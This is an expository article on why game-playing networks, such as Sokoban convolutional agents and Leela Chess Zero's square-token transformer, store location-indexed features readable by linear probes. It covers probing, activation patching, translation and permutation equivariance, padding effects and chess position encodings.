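# Convolutional networks and one-token-per-square transformers as sources of location-indexed features in game-playing agents

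## What it means for a feature to have a location

A neural network that plays a board game turns each board position into large arrays of numbers, called activations, and computes a move from them. In some of these networks, the arrays keep the layout of the board. A location-indexed feature is information about one place in the game world that the network stores at the matching place in these arrays, where a very small classifier can read it. Researchers have found such features in convolutional networks, which are best known for image recognition. They have also found them in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, when the transformer gives every square its own place in its sequence. The two designs treat space differently, so the features may be easy to read for the same reason in both or for a different reason in each.

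*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The agent, a network that receives the current board and picks the next move, had learned by trial and reward on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next push a box off it up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it again. The answer cannot be read from the board alone, because it depends on moves the agent has yet to make. The agent's activations hold 32 numbers at the position corresponding to each square, and a classifier given only those numbers did far better than the same kind of classifier given only the square's visible contents. When the researchers ran it on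 all 64 squares and drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows tended to join into routes from boxes to targets.

### Two kinds of activation array

The Sokoban agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a convolutional network with a memory that it carries from one move to the next. A convolutional layer computes its output at each place from a small window of its input around that place, 3 by 3 in this agent. It multiplies the numbers in the window by learned weights and uses the same weights at every place, which is called weight sharing. The result is an array of height by width by channels, where each channel is a two-dimensional grid. In the DRC, the memory of each layer, called its cell state, measures 8 by 8 by 32. This array can be divided into 32 grids, each the size of the board, or into 64 columns of 32 numbers, one column for each square. The classifier in the example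 takes one column as input.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines another convolutional case, a network with 15 convolutional layers that had learned to walk through a maze to a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 numbers. The game grid is 25 by 25, so each position in a channel covers a patch of maze somewhat larger than one square, and the researchers rescale one grid to match the other.

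The main example in chess is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, and so are some versions of Leela's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies a transformer version. A transformer operates on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or fragments of words. In Leela's transformer, each token stands for one of the 64 squares, and for the same square at every layer. Each of these square tokens carries a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, so the array measures 64 by 768.

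*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes how a token's vector develops. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the vector is a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions. The paper calls this sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information from the residual streams of some tokens to those of others. The rest of the layer, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately, with the same weights.

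In both arrays, the part of the index that picks out a place on the board is the position axis. This is height by width in a convolutional network and the token index in a transformer. A convolutional layer builds neighbourhood into this axis because its window joins only nearby places. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, as Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer*, so the designer has to add a position encoding, which specifies which square each token stands for or how the squares relate to one another. In the Leela version that Jenner and colleagues used, this encoding is a string of 64 zeros and ones for each square, marking the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

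### Three senses of "easy to read"

The classifier in the Sokoban example is a linear probe. It takes a vector of activations *g*, computes a score *w*ₖ · *g* for each class *k*, where *w*ₖ is a vector of learned weights for that class, and picks the class with the highest score. Researchers fit these weights on positions whose correct class they know, and leave the network unchanged. They keep the probe simple so that it has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

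"Easy to probe" can mean that one knows which activations to examine. Bush and colleagues gave their probe only the column of activations at the square in question because they assumed, as they state explicitly, that the agent represents facts about a square at that square's position. They expect this assumption to fail for some other agents, such as those built from fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input and there is no position axis. Probing those agents would require a whole-board probe, a classifier that takes all of a layer's activations at once.

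Having a location can also mean that a single probe, a small classifier with one set of weights, can read the feature at every square. Knowing where to look does not guarantee this. A network might store the push direction for each square in that square's own column but encode it differently in the corner than in the centre, so that 64 separate probes would be needed. A shared probe works only to the extent that the encoding is the same everywhere.

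A probe that reads one column of the 8-by-8-by-32 state and assigns one of five classes has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, not counting one constant per class. A shared probe uses the same 160 weights for every square. A whole-board probe reads all 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers in the state, so it needs 2,048 × 5 = 10,240 weights to classify a single square and 64 times as many to classify all of them.

| Way of reading the push direction | Inputs per answer | Weights for one square | Weights for all 64 squares |
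|---|---|---|---|
| Shared probe | 32 | 160 | 160 |
| A separate one-square probe at each square | 32 | 160 | 10,240 |
| Whole-board probe | 2,048 | 10,240 | 655,360 |

For the same five-way classification on Leela's 64-by-768 array, a shared probe would need 3,840 weights, while a whole-board probe for all squares would need about 15.7 million. The shared probe also gets more training examples from each position. Bush and colleagues trained on about 106,600 board positions, each of which provides 64 labelled squares for fitting the shared weights. That gives about 6.8 million examples in all, though many are near-duplicates. A whole-board probe's weights for any one square get only one label per position. A whole-board probe can therefore do badly even when the information is present, because it has too many weights to fit.

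Bush and colleagues trained probes with 10,240 weights to predict which action the agent would take a given number of steps later, a target with one value for the entire board. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, which counts against the idea that the agent stores its plan as a list of future actions. The result does not measure how well a whole-board probe would recover push directions.

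Finally, a feature can be easy to read without a probe because a single channel is already a map of it. In the maze network, channel 55 has high values where the cheese is, and Mini and colleagues picked out 11 such channels among the 128 by eye. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report the same for a DRC that plays Sokoban. They inspected every channel by hand and found many in which a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. They could then read the plan from the channels without the probes that they and others had used before.

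Having individually meaningful channels is a stronger property than having a successful shared probe, which may draw on a weighted mixture of all 32 channels even if none is meaningful alone. There is a specific reason not to expect this property in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the embedding space, and rotate every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Any one of Leela's 768 embedding dimensions, laid out over the 64 squares, therefore need not form a map of anything, even where a weighted sum of all 768 forms a very good one.

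### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can recover information that plays no part in the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three whole numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. A hidden layer computes three values, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network returns only the second value. Given 2, 5 and 1, the hidden values are 7, 8 and 1, and the output is 8. The first hidden value has no effect on the output, which would still be 8 if the 7 were changed to any other number. Yet a probe on that value recovers *i* + *j* perfectly on every input, which could easily lead someone to conclude wrongly that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

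In board games, it is easy to mistake information that a probe can find for information that the network uses, because the input is already laid out as a board. Every piece enters the network at its own square, and a probe that finds the piece there some layers later may have found only what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which remains from earlier processing but is never used in later computation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal experiments should then confirm. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a probe relies on with those that the model relies on. Removing shared features flipped the model's output far more often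 than removing features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features disturbed the probe's answer but not the model's behaviour.

The usual causal experiment is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on one input, overwriting some of its activations with those saved from a run on a different input, and observing the change in the output. If the activations have a position axis, the patch can be limited to one position. Jenner and colleagues take a chess puzzle and a "corrupted" copy that differs by one small change, such as an added pawn. They run Leela on the original, but insert the vector from the corrupted run at one layer and one square. In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6, which forces a pawn capture and allows a rook to give checkmate on h4. In the middle layers,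 patching h4 disrupts the choice of the knight move most, although that square matters only two moves later. Patching most other squares has little effect.

Mini and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their 11 cheese-tracking channels. They replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze and looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. The cheese was always in or near that corner during training. The network's preferred action at that square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels do pass the cheese's location on to the output, along with a little other information. The researchers also set one of the 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value, and the network often walked toward the corresponding part of the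 maze.

An effect from a patch shows that the output depends on something in the overwritten activations, but not what that something is. A probe can identify information in the activations without showing that the output depends on it. Better probe performance also doesn't necessarily mean that intervening will have a larger effect. In a DRC with nine layers, Bush and colleagues found that probes read the push direction somewhat better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but adding the probe's own weight vectors to the activations redirected a box much more often at layer 6. They suggest that the agent holds its plan for the boxes at several layers and alters it at only one.

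### Candidate explanations

One explanation for why these features are easy to read is weight sharing. If the same weights process every square, then the same local situation should produce the same activations wherever it occurs on the board, and a probe that works at one square should work at the others. Formally, convolution is translation equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the activations by the same amount and changes nothing else. A transformer without a position encoding is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Taufeeque and colleagues use this explanation when they attribute their readable channels to the DRC repeating one computation at every square. It accounts most directly for the success of shared probes, but it is limited because real networks can break the symmetry. Position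 encodings, for example, are added so that a transformer can treat squares differently.

Another possible explanation is the layout. If a network has a slot for every square from the input onward, information about a square can naturally stay in that square's slot, whether or not the slots share weights. A network with 64 slots and different weights for each might well have features with locations, even though a shared probe might still fail on it. Monroe and colleagues argue for this layout in chess transformers. They say that with squares as tokens, each token can specialize in its own square instead of representing the entire board, and researchers can attribute activations to squares. They contrast this with chess models that use past moves or whole channels as tokens.

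The remaining explanation is that features have locations because of what training rewards, and above all because of the output head, the last part of the network, which turns activations into a choice of move. Leela's head computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible move from only two vectors, those of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Information about a knight move to g6 can therefore affect that move's score only if it reaches one of those two squares by the last layer. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, measured how much of the causal effect on a move's probability came from features on its two squares. The share rose with depth and was close to 100% by the last layers, which they describe as consistent with the design of the head. However, they studied only one Leela network, so they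 had no version with a different head for comparison.

The DRC has no such head. It feeds its entire final state through a fully connected layer and scores only the agent's next action, so its output stage does not require it to represent a box's push direction at that box's square. The game may instead favour this arrangement, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its immediate neighbours. Bush and colleagues gave this dependence as a reason to expect square-by-square concepts before they had trained a probe.

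These explanations are compatible, and they are hard to tell apart in the networks where researchers first found location-indexed features. The maze solver and the DRC both combine shared weights with a layout that follows the game grid. Leela has these two properties and also a head that reads square by square.

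## What convolution and square tokens each build in

A network's architecture guarantees some of its properties, whatever values the weights take. One is weight sharing, which convolutional networks and square-token transformers both have. The two designs differ in the symmetry that accompanies weight sharing and in how far information can travel within one layer. Ordinary engineering choices weaken the symmetry in both, sometimes deliberately and sometimes as a side effect.

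### Convolution on a strip of squares

A one-dimensional board with one number per square is enough to show how a convolutional layer works. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, write the layer as

*y*(*t*) = Σⱼ *f*(*j*) · *x*(*t* − *j*), with *j* running from −*k* to *k*.

Here *x*(*t*) is the input at square *t*, *y*(*t*) is the output there, and *f* is a filter of 2*k* + 1 learned numbers. The filter is the same at every square, which is called weight sharing. The argument is the same for a real board, where *t* is a pair of coordinates, *x*(*t*) is a column of channels, and each *f*(*j*) is a matrix. A layer with a 3-by-3 window and 32 channels in and out therefore has nine 32-by-32 matrices.

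Suppose the whole input moves by *s* squares, so that the new input is *x*′(*t*) = *x*(*t* − *s*). The new output is

*y*′(*t*) = Σⱼ *f*(*j*) · *x*(*t* − *j* − *s*) = *y*(*t* − *s*),

which is the old output moved by *s* squares. This is translation equivariance. Operations that treat each square separately and identically, such as adding a constant or replacing negative numbers with zero, preserve it, and so does stacking one equivariant layer on another.

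One example uses a strip of eight squares and the filter *f*(−1) = 1, *f*(0) = 2, *f*(1) = 3. The input is a single piece, written as a 1 among zeros, and the same filter runs twice.

| Piece on | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Square 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 10, 12, 9, 0, 0, 0 |
| Square 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 9, 0 |
| Square 1 | 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 12, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

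Moving the piece from square 3 to square 5 shifts both rows of numbers by two squares and changes nothing else, so the piece's own square holds a 10 after two layers in both cases. With the piece on square 1, that square holds a 7, because the strip ends there. The proof assumed a strip without ends, where the first layer would put a 1 on square 0 and the second layer would multiply it by 3 and add the result to square 1. A probe that detects the piece by a value of 10 would therefore miss it at the edge.

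### Edges, strides and flattening

The worked strip uses zero padding, a common practice that treats every square beyond the edge as a zero. Kayhan and van Gemert count how many windows each input square enters with this padding. If the window is three squares wide, an interior square enters three windows and an end square enters two. In two dimensions the counts multiply, giving nine for an interior square, six for an edge square and four for a corner.

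The effect spreads inward with depth. If each layer also adds a constant, the ends can be detected even on an empty strip. After the first layer every square holds the same number, but in the second layer the end squares can differ because they have a padded zero next to them instead of that number. Each further layer can carry the difference one square further in, so on a board eight squares wide it can reach the central squares by the fifth layer.

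Trained convolutional networks can learn to detect position from the edges of an image. Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same small image in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a black background and trained networks to classify which corner it was in. A single convolutional layer with one 5-by-5 filter, followed by taking the maximum over all positions, did this perfectly. They then added a black border to test how far from the edge networks could still detect position. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, could still do so with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel of an ordinary 224-by-224 image is that far from an edge, and a game board is far smaller.

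Published results appear to conflict on whether convolutional networks can encode absolute position without padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) concludes that zero padding drives these networks to encode absolute position and that they cannot do so without padding. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found that position was much harder to recover from the image network VGG16 when its padding was removed. But Kayhan and van Gemert rank unpadded convolution as the type most prone to exploiting position.

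The two claims are compatible because they concern different outputs. An unpadded layer computes an output only where the whole window fits, and each output is the same function of its window, so no single activation can depend on its position. But squares near the edge fall in fewer windows, so a summary over the whole array, such as a maximum, can miss a pattern there that it would detect elsewhere. A shared probe reads one position at a time, so padding is what matters for probing. Game-playing networks almost have to use padding, because three unpadded 3-by-3 layers would shrink an 8-by-8 board to 2 by 2, and most squares would no longer have a matching position.

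Designers also mark the edges deliberately. Taufeeque and colleagues describe an extra boundary channel in the Sokoban DRC's input, with ones along the edge of the grid and zeros inside. The training levels also have walls all along the edge, so the picture of the level contains the same information. Leela's input includes a plane, or board-sized grid, filled with ones. *UniMaia* (2026), which builds on Leela's networks, explains that this plane helps identify the board's boundaries. In a convolutional network with zero padding, a 3-by-3 filter that sums this plane outputs 9 in the interior, 6 on an edge and 4 in a corner.

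Leela's transformers still receive this plane, but it cannot serve the same purpose there because it gives every square token the same extra 1, which doesn't help tell the squares apart. Monroe and colleagues call it a relic of the convolutional versions.

Striding also breaks the symmetry, because a layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second output. In the worked strip, keeping squares 1, 3, 5 and 7 after one layer gives 0, 2, 0, 0 for a piece on square 3 and 0, 0, 2, 0 for a piece on square 5. For a piece on square 4, it gives 0, 1, 3, 0, which is not a shifted copy of either. The layer is equivariant only to shifts by a multiple of the stride. So in a network whose channels are coarser than its game grid, such as the maze solver, a one-square move can change the values in a channel as well as their positions.

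Flattening removes the symmetry entirely. It joins all positions into one long list for a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for every position. The DRC ends this way, so the complete network can only play on the 10-by-10 grid size it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues replace this output stage, which has about 800,000 parameters, with a 135-parameter classifier that predicts the network's next action from the last layer's activations with 77.9% accuracy. With this classifier, the convolutional body also works on grids two to three times larger in area. So most of what the body learned does not depend on exact position in the original grid, even though padding and the boundary channel would have allowed it to.

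### Self-attention has no geometry of its own

In a transformer, let *x*(*i*) be the vector of square token *i*, with *d* numbers. An attention head has three learned matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*. It first computes a score for every pair of squares, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and finally takes a weighted sum. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, an earlier paper on the Chessformer design, give the steps as follows:

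*e*(*i*, *j*) = (*x*(*i*)*Q*) · (*x*(*j*)*K*) / √*d*

*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp *e*(*i*, *j*) / Σₘ exp *e*(*i*, *m*)

*z*(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*j*)*V*

The square numbers *i* and *j* serve only as labels in these formulas. To see what this implies, reorder the tokens with a permutation π, so that *x*′(*i*) = *x*(π(*i*)). The new scores are *e*′(*i*, *j*) = *e*(π(*i*), π(*j*)). The sum in the second line runs over all squares and so has the same value in any order, which gives *a*′(*i*, *j*) = *a*(π(*i*), π(*j*)). Then

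*z*′(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*(π(*i*), π(*j*)) *x*(π(*j*))*V* = *z*(π(*i*)),

because the last sum also runs over all squares. The outputs are the old ones in the new order. The feed-forward part of each layer works token by token and keeps this property, and so does a whole stack of layers. Romero and Cordonnier (2020), in *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision*, prove the general result, that attention without a position encoding is permutation equivariant.

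Shifts are a special case of reorderings if squares that leave the board on one side return on the other. So the bare transformer has more symmetry than a convolutional network, and far too much for a board game. Suppose a chess transformer receives only the current position and has no position encoding. All empty squares start with the same vector. Swapping two of them changes neither the input nor any layer's output, so the two squares have identical vectors at every layer. No probe could then distinguish an empty square that a rook attacks from one that it does not. All the white pawns would share one vector as well. All information about how the 64 squares are arranged has to come from the position encoding.

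### Where the designs part

In both kinds of layer, the output at square *i* is a sum over squares *j* of a matrix applied to the input *x*(*j*). In a convolutional layer, that matrix depends on the displacement from *j* to *i* and is zero outside a small window. In an attention head, the matrix is always *V*, multiplied by a weight *a*(*i*, *j*) that the head computes from the contents of the squares. Neither layer has separate weights for particular squares, so weight sharing alone cannot explain any difference in how easily the two kinds of network can be probed.

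A convolutional layer has neighbourhoods and directions built in, since it has one matrix for "the square above" and another for "the square to the left". A transformer with a position encoding can learn the same relations, because attention layers can express any convolutional layer, a result Romero and Cordonnier cite from earlier work. Nine heads that each attend to a single displacement would reproduce a 3-by-3 window, except at the edges.

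Convolution with 3-by-3 windows also moves information at most one square per layer, so a queen on a1 needs seven layers to affect the activations at h8, while attention needs only one. Monroe and Chalmers give this as the reason convolution suits chess poorly. However, convolutional networks can add shortcuts. The DRC takes the mean and maximum of its activations over the whole grid and feeds a mixture of the two back to every square at its next step. This gives up locality but preserves translation equivariance, because the mixture is the same for every square and doesn't depend on where in the grid the activations occur.

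### Which games have the symmetry

Translation equivariance is useful to the extent that the rules of the game are the same everywhere on the board. The AlphaZero team took their convolutional network over from Go. Their paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), calls the rules of Go "translationally invariant" and says that this matches the weight sharing of convolutional networks. It adds that Go's rules refer to adjacent points, which matches the networks' local windows. The edge of the board is an exception even in Go, since a lone stone has four free neighbours in the middle and only two in a corner.

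The AlphaZero paper describes chess as "arguably, less innately suited" to a convolutional network. A pawn may advance two squares only from its second rank, and it promotes on the eighth. Pawns move only forward, castling differs between kingside and queenside, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The earlier Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero added all eight rotations and reflections of each position to their training data. AlphaZero did not, because such symmetries cannot be assumed in chess.

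Still, much of chess repeats across the board. A knight on b1 and a knight on d4 move by the same displacements, except where the edge of the board prevents a move. Chess also has a symmetry between the two players, which neither convolution nor attention builds in. According to Jenner and colleagues, Leela gets this symmetry from its input encoding, which turns the board so that the side to move always sits at the same indices and labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's instead of white or black.

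Sokoban is closer to Go because it depends on neighbouring squares. Its rules are the same everywhere, and the input shows the walls that make one place different from another, so a Sokoban network loses little by using the same computation at every square. A chess network, by contrast, needs some way to treat a pawn on the seventh rank differently from a pawn on the fourth.

### Position encodings in chess transformers

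The simplest encoding is the absolute embedding, a learned vector *c*(*i*) that the network adds to the token of square *i*. The attention score between two squares then has four parts. One compares the contents of the two squares, two compare the content of one with the position of the other, and the last depends only on the two positions. The last part lets a head learn a fixed pattern, such as attending along a file. But nothing requires the vectors of neighboring squares to be related. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) states that absolute embeddings leave no non-trivial equivariance. According to Romero and Cordonnier, the model therefore has to learn to recognize the same pattern separately at every position.

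Two-dimensional relative biases leave the tokens unchanged and add to each attention score a learned number that depends only on the displacement between the two squares in files and ranks. Each coordinate of the displacement runs from −7 to 7, so 15 × 15 = 225 numbers per head cover all 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. For example, the step from b1 to c3 gets the same bias as the step from d4 to e6. Shifting all the tokens together changes neither the displacements nor the scores, so this encoding is translation equivariant.

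That again assumes a board without edges. Attention weights add up to 1 over the squares that exist. On the top rank, a head that favours the square directly above has no such square to attend to, so the weight goes to other squares and the output can differ from what it would be in the middle of the board. The edge can therefore affect a transformer with relative biases much as it affects a convolutional network through padding. The effect is weaker in the transformer because any set of weights gives the same average when all tokens are equal, whereas zero padding can mark the edge even on an empty board.

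An encoding can also be equivariant to the wrong shifts. Monroe and colleagues criticize a 2024 chess transformer by Ruoss and colleagues for this. It numbers the squares row by row and uses rotary embeddings, a relative encoding common in language models. In this numbering, the last square of one row and the first square of the next count as neighbours, and two opposite corners count as the farthest apart, although a bishop can travel between them in one move.

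The Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead gives each square a 64-number code that marks the squares a piece could reach from it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives the details for this network. The code ignores which pieces are on the board. It has a one for every square that a queen or a knight could reach, which covers the moves of all the other pieces, and a −1 for the square itself. A corner square therefore has 23 ones and a central square 35. The network appends this code to 112 numbers that describe the square's contents, the game history and similar facts. A learned layer then turns these 176 numbers into the square's 768-number token.

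The code works like an absolute embedding, even though its values express how squares are related. Every square has its own string of numbers, which becomes part of its token, and the layer that reads the string isn't built to treat equal displacements alike. Jenner and colleagues suspect that the exact choice of encoding makes little difference, because the model can learn how best to embed the information.

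This network also has a second source of geometry, smolgen, which computes attention biases from the position on the board. It compresses all 64 tokens into one vector and generates from it a 64-by-64 table of biases for each of the 24 heads in a layer. Each head adds its table to its scores before computing the weights. Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), the encoding in Chessformer, follows the same recipe. In the version that Monroe and colleagues used for their comparison of encodings, the steps are these:

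1. A linear map reduces each of the 64 tokens to 8 numbers, and the network joins them into a list of 512.
2. A further layer compresses the list to 32 numbers that describe the whole board.
3. From these, another layer computes 32 mixing coefficients for each head.
4. The coefficients blend 32 learned templates, each a 64-by-64 table of biases, into one table per head. All layers of the network use the same templates.

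GAB keeps none of the symmetries. Each template has a separate entry for every ordered pair of squares, so the bias from b1 to c3 can differ from the bias from d4 to e6. The joined list also gives every square its own weights, whereas the rest of the transformer shares weights across squares. In some models, Monroe and colleagues replace the joining step with an average over squares, but the templates remain specific to particular squares. In their model of human play, the biases for a given square and head had an average correlation of 0.77 between different game positions, so they are largely fixed, with some adjustment to the state of the game.

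A probe will find absolute embeddings and Leela's 64-number code because they go into the token itself, whereas relative biases, smolgen and GAB affect only how much each square draws from every other.

### Does chess favour the symmetric encoding?

Monroe and colleagues trained small transformers, differing only in their position encoding, to predict the moves Leela chose in games against itself. The models then played 200-game matches against each other without search. Elo is the usual scale of chess strength, and here the model with the absolute embedding is set to 0.

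| Position encoding | Parameters | Elo | Moves predicted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute embedding | 3.67 million | 0 ± 18 | 56.6% | 61.0% |
| Relative bias | 3.67 million | +40 ± 18 | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| GAB | 4.01 million | +83 ± 18 | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GAB, smaller model | 2.51 million | −4 ± 18 | 57.0% | 61.5% |

An advantage of 40 Elo corresponds to an expected score of about 56%, and an advantage of 83 Elo to about 62%. The GAB model has about 9% more parameters than the other two, but that probably doesn't explain its lead, since a smaller GAB model played as well as the absolute model with about a third fewer parameters.

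Relative biases, the only translation-equivariant option, came second to GAB, which has no symmetry. Treating equal displacements alike seems to work better than learning every square from scratch, but chess seems to have enough exceptions for a more flexible scheme to do better still. Unlike relative biases, however, GAB both treats every pair of squares separately and adapts to the position. The comparison included no encoding with only one of these properties.

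An earlier experiment by Monroe and Chalmers provides some indirect evidence on this point. They compared absolute embeddings, relative biases, and a third scheme that adds learned vectors for each pair of squares inside the attention formula and does not adapt to the position. Models using these schemes correctly predicted 57.4%, 58.2% and 59.3% of moves, respectively. So a fixed encoding can beat relative biases too, although the comparison is less clean because this one also adds information to what the tokens pass on.

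The benefit of relative biases also depends on the task. When Monroe and colleagues trained similar models to predict human moves, the absolute embedding reached 54.7%, the relative bias 54.6%, and GAB 55.4%. All of these figures measure how well the models play or predict moves. Neither paper fitted probes to the models it compared, so it remains unknown whether a more symmetric encoding makes the activations easier to probe.

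### One code for all squares, or several

Let *h*(*t*, *x*) be the activations at square *t* when the network receives board *x*. If *x*′ is *x* shifted by *s*, then a translation-equivariant network satisfies *h*(*t* + *s*, *x*′) = *h*(*t*, *x*). A probe therefore produces the same output at *t* + *s* on the shifted board as it did at *t* on the original. This holds for any probe, linear or not, and whatever the network has learned.

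Convolution guarantees matching activations at two squares only when the whole regions that influence them are shifted copies of each other. After a few layers that region covers the entire board, and two positions from real games are almost never shifted copies of each other, so similar local situations may produce different activations when their surroundings differ. Padding, a boundary channel or a position encoding removes the guarantee even for shifted copies.

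A shared probe can still work when tokens carry position information. Suppose that each of Leela's tokens includes an added constant vector *c*(*i*) for its square *i*. The score of a linear probe with weights *w* then includes a term *w* · *c*(*i*), which can vary from square to square. The differences between the 64 vectors span at most 63 of the token's 768 dimensions, so there is a subspace of at least 705 dimensions from which *w* can be chosen to make this term the same for every square. One probe can then read the feature on every square, as long as the feature extends into that subspace.

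If the network combines position with a feature, a linear probe shared across squares can fail to read the feature, even when the information is at the right square and the network's weights are the same everywhere. Let *f* be 1 if some fact holds at a square and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be 1 at the edge of the board and 0 elsewhere. A layer can compute |*f* − *p*| with the same weights at every square. The result equals *f* in the interior and 1 − *f* at the edge. One probe for the interior and another for the edge would each read *f* without error. A single linear probe cannot read *f* at all squares, even if it also receives *p*, because no weighted sum of |*f* − *p*| and *p* separates the cases where *f* is 1 from those where it is 0.

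Shared weights therefore allow a network to use one code for all squares, though position information also lets it use several. There is still reason to expect a common code in many cases, because the later layers that read the activations also apply the same weights at every square. If an earlier layer encoded a feature differently at the edge, every later layer that needs the feature would have to undo the difference. Leela's policy head, which scores the moves, also processes every square with the same weights, which is another reason to expect a code that does not vary. Its value head, which estimates the result of the game, uses shared weights to reduce each token to 32 numbers, then flattens them into a list of 2,048. After that it has separate weights for each square, as the DRC's output stage does, so it could read a different code at each square just as easily.

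## Reading board positions from convolutional channels

Only experiments on trained networks can settle whether a convolutional network uses the same code for every square and which facts it stores about each one. The most detailed experiments are on agents that play Sokoban.

### The Sokoban agents

A DRC passes the board through a convolutional encoder and then through a stack of ConvLSTM layers, which are convolutional layers with a memory. The main agents studied by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues have three such layers. They run through the stack three times before each move, for nine layers of computation, and each run is called a tick.

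A layer keeps two arrays of 32 channels, its cell state *c* and its output *h*, also known as the hidden state. At each tick it computes four more arrays of the same size, *i*, *j*, *f* and *o*, by 3-by-3 convolution. The inputs to these convolutions are the encoder's output, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own output from the previous tick. The bottom layer has no layer below it and receives the top layer's previous output instead. The update is

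*c* ← *f* ⊙ *c* + *i* ⊙ *j*

*h* = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so every channel has its own multiplier at every square. The entries of *f* and *j* lie between 0 and 1. They set how much of the old content stays and how much of the new content, *i*, enters. The entries of *o* lie between −1 and 1 and scale the output.

The two agents are separate networks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on an 8-by-8 board, with each square given to the network as one of seven symbols. It solves 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind it trained on. The network in Taufeeque and colleagues was trained for two billion steps on colour images of a 10-by-10 grid.

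The two agents also seem to differ in the shortcut that pools activations over the whole grid. Taufeeque and colleagues can run the body of their network on larger grids, so its shortcut cannot have weights tied to particular squares. In the equations Bush and colleagues give for their agent, the pooled values go through a layer with separate weights for every square. That agent is therefore not strictly translation equivariant, even far from the edges. It could more easily have learned different codes for different parts of the board, so the success of a shared probe on it is more informative.

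### One square against its surroundings

Bush and colleagues probed for two targets at each square. Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each target has five classes, the four directions and "never". The labels change during play. Once the agent has stepped onto a square, the square's approach label refers to the agent's next visit, or becomes "never" if there won't be one.

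The researchers trained the shared probe, which reads only a square's own 32 numbers, and a second probe that reads the 3-by-3 patch around the square. The second probe has 288 inputs and 1,440 weights. Both read a layer's cell state after the last tick. The baselines are the same two kinds of probe trained on the raw board.

The researchers used the macro F1 score because most squares belong to the class "never", which would make accuracy misleading. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes. The figures below are averages of the published class scores.

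| Target and probe input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The one-square baseline for box pushes shows why the average over classes matters. It scores 0.96 on "never" but zero on up, down and left, which it never predicts. The probe cannot predict where a box will go just from the box's presence on a square.

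Widening the input to nine squares doubles the baseline's score but raises the cell-state probes' scores much less. The same pattern appeared with 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 patches. The researchers conclude that the agent stores these facts at individual positions instead of spreading them over neighbouring ones.

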